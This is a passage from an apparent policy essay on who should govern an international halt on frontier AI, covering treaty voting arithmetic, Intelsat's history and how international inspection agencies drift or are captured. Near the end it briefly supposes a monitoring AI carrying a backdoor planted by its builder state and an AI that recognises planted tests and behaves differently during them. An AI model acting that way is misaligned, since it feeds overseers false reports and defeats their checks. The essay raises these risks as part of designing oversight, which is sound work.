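Scher and colleagues keep their Executive Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect to add other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but until then, any majority needs both the United States and China.

A related draft treaty appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its Article XIV, a majority of the council can approve changes to definitions and methods, but changes to the treaty's purpose or voting procedures need a formal amendment. If a US ally joined the United States and China on a council with these rules, the two allies could change what counts as prohibited research over China's objection. China would probably block any new member it expected to vote with the Americans.

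The Consortium has even less procedure. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two powers would audit each other's data centres and raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Other countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

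A forum critique, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, points out that the scenario doesn't say what happens when the two powers disagree. The scenario leaves the decision on a doubtful training method to a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". The critique argues that this describes a power struggle, which agreements are supposed to replace. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to allow outcomes that the balance of power alone would not produce. Leaders would also hesitate to let a rival destroy their data centres, as the scenario's deterrence plan requires, without knowing how they would settle disputes before it came to that.

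Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose. He thinks the threat of mutual destruction and openness about research would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise the rest, and he invited critics to suggest something better.

His answer is reasonable for a deal between rivals who each keep their own AI. It doesn't work for a recipient that takes over an enforcement system, because someone has to know whose instructions the system should follow when the two governments disagree.

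The critic also doubts that any rule could satisfy both powers, because neither would accept being outvoted or letting other countries break a tie. This problem is easier under a halt than in *AI 2040*, where the Consortium has to keep agreeing on how far to raise its ceiling. Under a halt, the limits can stay the same when the council deadlocks. But fixed limits become weaker as algorithms improve, so the council could agree at the start that the training limit will fall threefold every year unless both powers vote to stop it. A limit of 10^24 operations would then fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years.

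### What MacAskill's votes add up to

MacAskill's nine founders are the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join, and he invites China only as an ordinary member because he assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder.

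Members vote in proportion to their equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% is for sale to other members. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

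If every share votes, the arithmetic works out as follows:

- The United States can carry any ordinary decision alone, and nobody can pass one without it.
- It can also block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%.
- Any four founders can block a major decision, because the other five fall short of the six approvals needed. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them could do this with 7.5% of the votes.
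- All nine founders together have 67%, barely above the two-thirds they need. If one of the smaller founders with an average share dissented, the rest would have about 65% and would need votes from outside the group.
- All the other countries together have 33%, so they can never block something on which the founders are unanimous.

But not every share will vote. Companies and individuals can buy equity without getting votes, and MacAskill would sell the 23% in stages, so some of it would have no owner at first. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote their 10%, since the plan lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If the body counts only the shares that can vote, the American position becomes much stronger:

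| Shares that vote | US share of the votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | 100% |

Once 22% or more of the equity carries no vote, the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes. To pass a major decision, it would then need only five other founders to agree. The plain-English treaty in MacAskill's appendix includes the two-thirds requirement but leaves out the founders' approval. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so under that wording the United States might be able to rewrite it alone in the early years.

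MacAskill says many of his specifics are surely wrong, and this mistake is easy to fix. The treaty could include the founders' rule and count votes as a percentage of all shares, including any that can't vote. If companies then owned the whole 23%, the United States would need 14.7 of the 25 percentage points that other countries held.

### Adapting the plan to a halt

MacAskill's plan is already close to a halt for everyone outside the project. Members agree not to train models using more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval, and countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade. To make the plan a full halt, the founders would have to apply the limit to the project too and lower it a great deal. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit.

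The votes would then need a new basis. Countries invest in Intelsat for AGI because they expect a share of enormous profits, but a body that trains no new models would earn little beyond fees for using existing ones. If votes depended on contributions to the budget instead, rich countries could buy influence over inspections. Writing fixed votes into the charter would be simpler.

The list of major decisions would also have to change. MacAskill leaves raising the training limit to the organisation but doesn't list it as a major decision, so the United States could apparently raise it with its ordinary majority. In a halt, that would let one government restart the race. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself, and four founders together could block one against an ally.

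A halt needs nearly the opposite arrangement. Relaxing the limits should be hard and require the main rivals to agree. Penalties should be easier to approve, and the accused country shouldn't vote on them. But a great power may refuse to join on those terms, as happened when the UN's founders debated the veto.

The deadline for new terms would no longer work either, because it depends on when AGI arrives. A successful halt might prevent AGI altogether, in which case the interim rules would last until 2045. If the enforcement system already counted as AGI, the founders would have at most five years.

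### How Intelsat's founders renegotiated

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an organisation that began under American control but became less so over time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its early history. The United States was well ahead in communications satellites, and wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to set up a global satellite system with other nations.

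American officials decided within a month not to negotiate through the UN. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would insist on one vote per state. In August 1964, two years after the law that created COMSAT, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

Votes in Intelsat depended on telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, partly because long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii counted. The founders capped the total share that new members could get, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so some European support was necessary.

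For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it forever. A halt could use a similar rule for penalties so that a violator's allies could not keep postponing them. The rule should never apply to relaxing the limits.

The Europeans accepted American control partly because they couldn't build a rival system, and partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in February 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage. Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition lasting until 1979. It also added an assembly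 in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for approving separate satellite systems.

Intelsat later lost business to those separate systems and to fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support it, and in 2001 its members privatised it.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant founder will sometimes keep a promise to share power, but much weaker evidence about a halt. The United States gave up control of a telephone business, and its armed forces had their own satellites. Intelsat could also survive having competitors. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small and did little harm, whereas one small project outside a halt could build a superintelligence.

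### A club of democracies or a US-China core

MacAskill prefers a club of democracies. He thinks democratic countries are more likely to reflect on moral questions and compromise, and that a coalition of them is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single member. Each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. A club can also form quickly, as Intelsat did, and the Five Eyes countries already share secret information.

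But in his own comparison, he acknowledges that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. This risk matters much more for a halt than for a project that expects to stay ahead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If those shares still hold, China would have about 3 million of roughly 20 million frontier chips, far more than a country needs to train a frontier model.

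A club could still halt China's AI development without its consent if the enforcement system could shut down Chinese data centres. That would mean attacking the economy of a nuclear power and then keeping up the pressure for decades. Clubs also tend to have goals besides a halt. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to cooperate on AI infrastructure so that they can "pull ahead". China would have little reason to believe such a coalition had stopped its own research.

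A US-China core avoids this problem by including the two countries most able to race. Alexander also argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. The forum critique questions whether China's leaders would see it this way, since China leads in batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, and they may not believe that a gap of some months in AI would be fatal. The United States has a reason to refuse because it would give up its lead.

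The first two objections listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* are that America would never agree and that China would never agree. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who believes this should start looking for an alternative. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who wrote the scenario individually put the chance that Plan A happens at between 3% and 15%.

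Current diplomacy provides limited support for both routes. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. These countries have formed a club, but not one intended to stop AI development. The United States and China have agreed to talk. Before their leaders met in September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation might be possible.

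### Fairness to the excluded countries

Neither group represents most of the world's people. MacAskill's founding group has about 9% of them, and the United States and China together have about 21%. Both exclude India, the most populous democracy. MacAskill concedes that his group is "unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

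His plan divides the 10% reserved for countries in good standing half equally and half by population. Each country would get about 0.05% on average, a thousandth of the American share. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get board seats, so most of these countries wouldn't have one. They would accept a ban on frontier training in exchange for some profits, cheap but restricted access to AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

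Excluded countries might resist if they control something that others need. Abecassis and colleagues urge middle powers to build advanced AI together, and cite Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. They argue that these countries will otherwise become increasingly dependent on the United States and China. A halt run by those two countries would make that dependence permanent unless it also guaranteed others access to existing AI.

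MacAskill lists threats that countries could use to get a place in his project, including refusing to sell chipmaking machines to the United States and selling them to China instead. These threats would be just as useful against a halt that ignored those countries. The Netherlands could have more influence through ASML's machines than through any share of the votes. Alexander is less worried, because he thinks the chipmaking countries outside the United States and China are "client states kept on very short leashes". But inspectors would need these countries' cooperation for decades, and alliances could change in that time.

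A halt removes one reason for excluded countries to resist a multinational body. Countries left out of a project to build superintelligence have to fear that its members will soon dominate them. Under a halt, they have to fear the enforcement system instead, and the possibility that members are cheating. Letting them help inspect the members' data centres would therefore reassure them more than a tiny share of the profits.

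### Whether the founders would give up control

The most serious objection to a new body is that its founders could make their position permanent. One reader of the forum critique argued that the governments carrying out any plan for sharing power could change it to keep the power themselves, and would always have reason to. A defender of *AI 2040* answered that rule by several governments, some of them democracies, would still be much less bad than rule by a single dictator. The critic doubted that the smaller democracies would have any influence, because China would object to being outvoted.

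Intelsat shows that a founder can agree to give up influence, but the conditions were favourable. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it thought it would lose anyway. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows. A halt can also make it less willing, because it stops others from catching up.

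MacAskill's deadline is also weak because his draft doesn't say what happens if members miss it. The United States could reject every proposed amendment, and the interim rules would presumably continue. A better treaty would reduce the founders' votes automatically. If the American share started at 52% and fell by three percentage points a year, the United States would lose its majority after one year and its power to block major decisions after seven. Only the founders' privileges should expire, since an expiry date on the limits themselves would invite a race.

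An automatic rule still needs someone to enforce it against the strongest member. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Without such a safeguard, a founding member that controlled the enforcement system could ignore the schedule.

### Judging a new body by the four tests

Competence is a new body's main strength, because its founders can recruit chip engineers and inspectors specifically for this job and include the countries that make the chips. It could also start quickly if it took on the holder's staff. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after the interim agreement because COMSAT had already ordered it. But COMSAT then managed the system for years, which raised doubts about whose interests it served, and a halt run by the holder's former employees would raise similar doubts.

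The body would resist capture poorly in all three designs. The United States would dominate MacAskill's version from the start. A US-China council would protect each power from the other, but the two could agree to exempt their own military laboratories, and no other country would have the votes to stop them. Adding a few chipmaking countries would help if they had real votes on exemptions and on any relaxation of the limits, where their interests differ most from those of the two powers.

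Legitimacy depends mainly on who can join and on what terms. Buchanan and Keohane's standard includes the consent of democracies that respect rights. The club does better on this than a US-China council, which has the agreement of only one government that even claims to be such a democracy. But the club would still leave most of these democracies without a real vote. Either body could improve by publishing the reasons for its decisions, admitting any country that accepts inspection, and giving members an assembly like the one Intelsat added in 1973. At the start, both would probably fall below a reasonable minimum of legitimacy, unless the alternative were control by a single government or company.

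The US-China core is clearly stronger on persistence because it includes both of the countries most likely to break a halt. But it depends on two governments continuing to want the same thing, and Intelsat's members lost interest after 37 years even though there was no hostility between them. A club that left China out would persist only if it could restrain China by force.

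## How international technical agencies drift or are captured

A joint inspectorate, a UN agency and a new coalition would all depend on technical staff to count chips, visit data centres and advise on limits. Even under a good charter, these staff may drift, meaning they pursue their own aims or stop trying hard, or a state or company may capture the agency. The evidence on both dangers comes from existing international bodies, none of which has run anything like an enforcement system.

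### Why states delegate and what they give up

Political scientists study these agencies with principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from economics. The member states are the principal, and the agency is their agent. The argument goes like this:

1. States need work done that they lack the expertise to do, or that they don't trust one another to do honestly. They create an agency and pay it to do the work.
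2. The agency's staff soon know more about the work than the governments do. Only the inspector knows how thoroughly she searched a building.
3. The staff have interests of their own, such as bigger budgets, easier work or policies they happen to favour. They can often act on these without any government noticing.
4. Governments respond with controls. They choose the agency's head, demand reports, and cut the budget or dismiss people when the work is bad. These controls cost money and never work perfectly, so the staff keep some freedom.

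*Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, defines "agency slack" as independent action that the principal doesn't want. It includes shirking, when staff do too little, and slippage, when they move policy towards their own preferences. Slack differs from discretion, which is the freedom that states grant on purpose. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit, but they had little real independence because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results.

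Hawkins and colleagues conclude that states can control international agencies about as well as governments control domestic ones, but they count a grant of authority as delegation only if whoever granted it can take it back. An agency that could disable any member's computers might refuse to give up its authority, and budget cuts and dismissals would then not work. The theory therefore applies to a halt only while someone outside the agency can shut down the enforcement system.

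Agencies can also fail without anyone acting selfishly. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in 1999 that the rules and culture that make bureaucracies effective also produce characteristic failures. Staff treat a procedure as the goal, apply one model to countries it doesn't fit, or make so many exceptions to a rule that breaking it becomes normal. People with the same training also tend to see problems the same way, and if nobody can measure success, nothing corrects them. An agency overseeing a halt would be especially prone to this, because inspectors who find no violations in a year can't tell whether there were none or they missed them all.

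### How often agencies drift

Slack is hard to measure because staff have reason to hide it. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks at how member states reacted. It uses audit reports on sixteen UN bodies to record four signs of displeasure: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a committee to watch the agency, cutting its budget and cutting its staff. By this measure, 11 of the 17 cases showed slack. The World Tourism Organization counts as two cases, one before and one after it reorganised.

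Slack was most clearly linked to who controlled hiring and promotion. It appeared in 10 of the 11 agencies whose own managers controlled these decisions, compared with 1 of the 6 where member states had more control. Where managers' control led to slack, it was usually combined with either wide access for outside groups or both a vague mandate and authority spread across many departments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had none of these features and showed little slack.

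Two agencies were exceptions. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime drifted even though donors controlled many of its jobs through earmarked funds (money given for a named purpose). Heldt and colleagues attribute this partly to a 1997 merger that left the office's two halves with separate budgets, which made it easy for managers to shift blame. Managers controlled hiring at the Food and Agriculture Organization, but it showed little slack, probably because many staff had short contracts and the mandate was narrow.

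Seventeen cases can't establish much, and the measure is biased. It records whether members were unhappy, so an agency that did whatever its strongest member wanted would probably appear to have no slack. Members can also disagree about whether an agency has drifted. Heldt and colleagues count UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011 as slippage because the United States objected and stopped paying its dues, although most of the member states that voted on admission were in favour.

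### How powerful states buy influence

The best statistical evidence on influence comes from the ten Security Council seats that countries hold for two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid developing countries received while they held a seat with what they received at other times. Between 1946 and 2001, American aid was 59% higher on average while a country held a seat. The increase was negligible in years when the Council was rarely in the news, but about 170% in the years of heaviest coverage. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back soon after it left.

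This timing makes innocent explanations less likely. If a seat merely drew attention to a country's poverty, aid should have stayed higher after the term ended. Nor could any country have arranged for its term to coincide with a crisis. Aid from UN agencies rose by only 8% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But UNICEF, which had always had an American head, gave members 63% more in the important years. Kuziemko and Werker point out that donors earmark some UNICEF money, so the United States may have been directing its own contributions rather than misusing other countries' money.

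International lenders show a similar pattern. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that UN Security Council members got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global horse trading*, by the same researchers, studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that Council members were more likely to be in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme. It also found some evidence that their loans came with fewer conditions.

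Those studies recorded who had a seat but not how they voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected all 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members that voted with the United States on everything in a given year received 42% more American aid, 51% more in IMF loans and 51% more in World Bank loans. Members that disagreed even once got no significant increase. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for each country's votes in the General Assembly, but it doesn't prove that money changed votes, since countries may have agreed with the United States for other reasons.

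They also found that the United States tended to reward friends directly and less friendly countries through the lenders, where voters at home were less likely to notice. Ecuador held a seat in 1991 and 1992 under a president who opposed many American policies. American aid to Ecuador fell, but World Bank lending to the country rose from $45 million in 1989 to $173 million in 1991. Ecuador voted for twelve resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two.

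Under a halt, the equivalent favour would be a lenient inspection or a licence for a doubtful project. Dreher and colleagues note that a lender can keep its reputation for neutrality if governments use it this way only occasionally. An inspectorate might likewise treat 99 sites fairly, ignore one military laboratory, and still appear to have an excellent overall record.

### The removal of José Bustani

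A powerful state can also target an agency's head. In 1997 the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verify that states have destroyed their chemical weapons. In 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second term, which would have lasted until May 2005.

In early 2002 the United States demanded that José Bustani resign as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), accusing him of mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. American officials denied this. When a motion of no confidence failed in the executive council in March, the United States called a special conference of all members. The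 United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget, and delegates feared the agency would lose this money if Bustani stayed. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so just under half of the members that voted or abstained supported his removal.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that officials whom members can remove at will are open to political pressure. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. By then a successor had been in office for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

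Bustani's is only one case, and his critics would say that members were correcting an agency head who had exceeded his mandate. But it shows that a fixed term and access to a court can get a wronged official compensation without protecting the agency's independence when it matters.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA's failure in Iraq had a different cause. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and confirmed that the nuclear fuel it had declared was still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and constructing secret plants elsewhere, in a programme that employed thousands of people.

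Member states had set up the system to check declared material, and many governments didn't want inspectors wandering around their industrial sites. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used it to search for an undeclared site. Over the years its staff, who were neither lazy nor bribed, had come to treat accounting for declared material as the whole job, much as Barnett and Finnemore would predict.

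After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq. Within months, with help from a defector and American intelligence, they had uncovered the enrichment programme. Two reforms followed:

- In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites and use intelligence from member states. The agency demanded one in North Korea the next year. North Korea refused, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council.
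- In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states declare much more of their nuclear industry, admit inspectors at short notice and let them take samples from the surroundings. It is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021.

The reforms made the IAEA more dependent on governments' intelligence, which can be wrong. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. The United States disagreed and invaded, but nobody found a revived programme. Two years later the American government opposed a third term for the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, but dropped its opposition when other governments wouldn't support it. The IAEA could resist pressure in 2003 partly because its staff could test the tips they received.

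### Why a cure for drift can invite capture

Most controls that keep staff obedient also give someone a way to misuse them.

| Control | How it limits drift | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Members can dismiss the head at any time | A head who ignores the mandate loses the job | So does a head who investigates a powerful member |
| Donors choose what to fund | Donors can stop paying for bad work | Donors can also stop paying for inspections they dislike |
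| Governments lend staff to the agency | Governments quickly learn what the agency is doing | Staff may put their own government first |
| Staff have short contracts | Nobody stays long enough to build a private empire | Staff need another job soon, perhaps at a company they inspect |
| The mandate is narrow | Staff have little room to follow their own preferences | Violators know where inspectors won't look |

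Permanent staff, guaranteed money and a broad mandate make an agency harder to bully, but also harder to correct if it drifts. Drift and capture are not equally dangerous in every part of a halt's work. Drift towards excessive strictness would waste some of the benefits of AI, whereas an inspectorate captured by a state that wants to race could let that state build a superintelligence. It therefore makes sense to accept some drift in inspections, where missing a violation is the worst outcome, and to keep tighter control over any decision to use force or end the halt.

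### An agency that keeps AI development stopped

Few people would be qualified to work for this agency, and most of them would come from the companies it polices. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI is easier to regulate than nuclear technology in one respect, because regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 big companies. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one, where each type of controlled equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But this concentration means that an expert who can recognise a disguised training run has probably worked for one of those companies, and may hope to return. Even an honest expert could share former colleagues' view that the limits are too strict.

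A long halt would make this worse. Nobody could legally train frontier models, so fewer people each year would have first-hand experience of training them. After fifteen years the agency might rely on ageing experts, or on people who had learned to train them in a secret project.

The experts would also have a lot of discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise training limits and that regulators be able to change the rules quickly. It suggests using tests of AI ability as a guide. If developers reach a given score with less computation than before, regulators would adjust the limit, leaving a wide margin because the tests are imprecise. Outsiders could check these adjustments against the tests, but only if they can see the tests and rerun them.

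Secrecy would often prevent that, and members would then find it hard to tell a justified secret from a favour. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison note that AI is harder to detect and that private developers play a larger role, which suggests that an AI inspectorate may achieve less than the IAEA has. One work in the review found that countries needed a lot of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because each risked exposing its secrets.

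The agency's money would come from very few governments. If the United States and China each paid half the budget, as they might under a treaty they led, either could cripple the agency by withholding its dues. The American share of the OPCW's budget was less than a quarter.

Using AI adds another layer of delegation. Governments would delegate to the agency, and its staff would delegate much of the monitoring to an AI that they might not fully understand. Staff couldn't motivate the AI with pay or promotion. They could only restrict it, check its work, modify it or shut it down. The agency could drift because of a fault in the AI's training, or be captured through a backdoor inserted by the state that built the AI. In either case, inspectors might unknowingly pass on false reports.

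### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Giving an agency's head one long term, with no renewal, would remove the pressure to please members before a reappointment. Bustani's case shows that a fixed term isn't enough if members can end it by a vote. A stronger rule would allow dismissal only for serious misconduct, after a ruling by independent judges, and keep the head in office until they ruled. This rule would have kept Bustani in office until at least 2003, but there is little direct evidence of how it would work in an inspection agency. It would also make a bad head harder to remove, so the judges would need a short deadline.

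Under assessed funding, members pay dues set by a fixed formula, so they can't choose which projects to support. UNICEF, which relies on voluntary contributions, gives more aid to countries while they sit on the UN Security Council, which is modest evidence against relying on such contributions. But governments can also refuse to pay assessed dues, as the United States did at UNESCO. A reserve would help the agency survive this. One year's budget would cover two years of missing dues from a state that pays 50% of the budget, or ten years from a state that pays 10%. These figures don't show that a reserve would be enough in practice, because no inspection agency has tested one that large against a determined great power.

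An automatic source of income would be safer still. In the 1990s the UN commission disarming Iraq relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and in 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its work to spy on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees, paid from a 0.8% levy on Iraqi oil sales. The new inspectors searched Iraq in 2002 and 2003 and resisted pressure to say that it possessed banned weapons. A levy on chip sales could also fund an AI agency, though it would give the agency a financial interest in more chips being sold.

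**Rival technical staffs.** The IAEA and the OPCW both send samples to laboratories in more than one country, so that no single laboratory decides the result. The forged Niger documents are good evidence that an agency's own experts should check what governments tell it. An AI inspectorate could give the same chip records to two teams whose staff and AI tools came from different countries. No one has measured how much this would reduce errors, and the teams would share blind spots if one company had built both teams' tools.

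Publishing votes lets citizens see whether their government protected a violator, but it also lets a government that has bought a vote check how it was cast. Security Council votes were public, and the extra money went to members that never disagreed with the United States. The lenders' decisions were much harder for the public to follow, which is partly why they were useful for hiding favours. A halt agency should therefore publish its exemptions and licences as well as its votes, even if it has to leave out technical details. Secret ballots would make buying votes harder, but citizens couldn't then hold their governments to account for how they voted.

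Outside auditors are good at finding problems and much worse at getting anyone to fix them. In 2010, thirteen years after the merger that created the UN's drugs and crime office, auditors found that its two halves were still duplicating many functions. But audits can also miss problems. A paperwork audit would probably have approved the IAEA's work in Iraq in 1990, because the inspectors were following their procedures.

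Planted violations test inspectors better than routine checks do. In 2015 undercover officials reportedly got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a weakness that routine checks had not revealed. Auditors of a halt could hide small clusters of chips and see whether the inspectors found them. If the inspectors found all 30 hidden clusters, the auditors could be 95% confident that the inspectors would miss fewer than about 10% of similar ones. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 clusters without a miss. These figures assume that real violators hide chips no better than the auditors do, and that the agency's AI doesn't recognise the tests and search harder during them.

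## Convening a global constituent assembly

An inspectorate depends on its charter, which governments would write under the options considered so far. A constituent assembly would write the charter instead, and would then normally disband. This makes it an unusual recipient of power, because it would decide who polices AI, under what rules and for how long, but would leave the policing to others.

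Nobody has ever convened an assembly with the authority to write a constitution for the whole world. The evidence therefore comes from unofficial attempts to write a world constitution, assemblies that wrote constitutions for countries or for Europe, and two recent proposals about AI.

### Attempts to write a world constitution

Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Richard McKeon and Giuseppe Borgese of the University of Chicago persuaded its chancellor, Robert Hutchins, to support a committee to draft a world constitution. Its members thought the new United Nations was far too weak. One of them, Rexford Tugwell, described it as "periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations" in a discussion reprinted in The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023).

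*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese et al., 1948) describes a complete world government. Voters would elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, which would meet for thirty days every third year and choose a president and a council of 99. Delegates would vote as individuals, so two Americans could vote on opposite sides. The government would have its own army, limit everyone else's weapons, raise taxes and supervise migration laws. With today's population, the convention would have about 8,300 delegates, including roughly 1,470 from India and 350 from the United States.

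The preamble declared that governments had decided to surrender their arms, but none had. The committee represented only its own members, nearly all of them academics in North America, and two of its thirteen members in 1946, including McKeon, were not among the eleven named on the final draft. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation records that two well-known magazines reprinted the draft and that it was widely discussed, but no second draft followed. Rosenboim's *Law, peace, and world order* recounts that the jurist Hans Kelsen, who wanted a world state himself, was one of its critics. The committee dissolved in June 1951, according to SNAC's archival profile, *Committee to Frame a World Constitution*. By then the Cold War had made the plan hopeless, since neither side would put its army under a government that the other might control.

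The organisers of the Peoples' World Convention planned to bypass governments by holding unofficial elections everywhere, with one delegate per million people, or about 2,500 in total. Henry Usborne, a Labour member of the British parliament, led the campaign, and its sponsors included Albert Einstein, Albert Camus and Thomas Mann. About 500 people from 45 countries came to Geneva between 30 December 1950 and 5 January 1951, and few of them had won an election, though Tennessee did send two delegates. The convention wrote no constitution, and The Harvard Crimson (1955) concluded that the movement had been largely ignored.

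Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, had more modest aims. Their 1958 book *World Peace through World Law* proposed to abolish war by rewriting the UN Charter. States would disarm in stages, a UN force would keep the peace, and an executive council without vetoes would replace the Security Council. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls this a minimalist plan, because the new body would not try to solve all of humanity's problems, though easier amendment rules would allow its powers to grow. Clark and Sohn represented only themselves, and their plan needed the agreement of the permanent members whose vetoes it would have removed. Their plan is still the closest of these attempts to a halt, which also needs a strong authority over one danger and little else.

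In 1958 the American economist Thane Read began asking governments and peoples to send delegates to a world constitutional convention. Martin Luther King, Bertrand Russell and five national governments signed his appeal. At a planning meeting in Milan in 1965, the organisers debated whether delegates of governments or of peoples should have more power. About 200 participants from 27 countries met at Interlaken in Switzerland on 27 August 1968, moved to Wolfach in West Germany on 2 September, and finished ten days later. Few had a mandate from voters. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia a week before the convention opened had kept Eastern Europeans away.

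The convention appointed a drafting commission led by Philip Isely, an American campaigner. In early 1972, Isely and three lawyers from India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka began turning his 19-page outline into the Constitution for the Federation of Earth. A second assembly of 138 delegates adopted it unanimously at Innsbruck on 27 June 1977. The constitution provides for a house for peoples, a house for nations, and a house of councillors for which universities and churches, among others, could nominate candidates. Its supporters then set up a Provisional World Parliament, which held fifteen sessions between 1982 and 2021. By 2024 no country had ratified the constitution.

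States could safely ignore all four attempts because the drafters had no power that governments wanted. Governments would have a strong reason to attend an assembly convened by the holder of an enforcement system if the assembly really could decide who would be able to shut down their computers. The failure of the earlier attempts is therefore good evidence against an assembly that appoints itself, but much weaker evidence against one that a holder has promised to obey.

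### Assemblies with real authority

| Assembly | Members | Drafting time | What happened to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | 55 delegates chosen by 12 states | Under 4 months | Nine states had ratified it by 21 June 1788, and all thirteen by 29 May 1790 |
| European Convention, 2002–03 | 105 politicians and officials | 16 months | 55% of French voters rejected the resulting treaty on 29 May 2005, and 62% of Dutch voters on 1 June |
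| Iceland, 2011 | 25 citizens | Under 4 months | 67% of voters supported it as the basis for a constitution on 20 October 2012, but parliament never enacted it |
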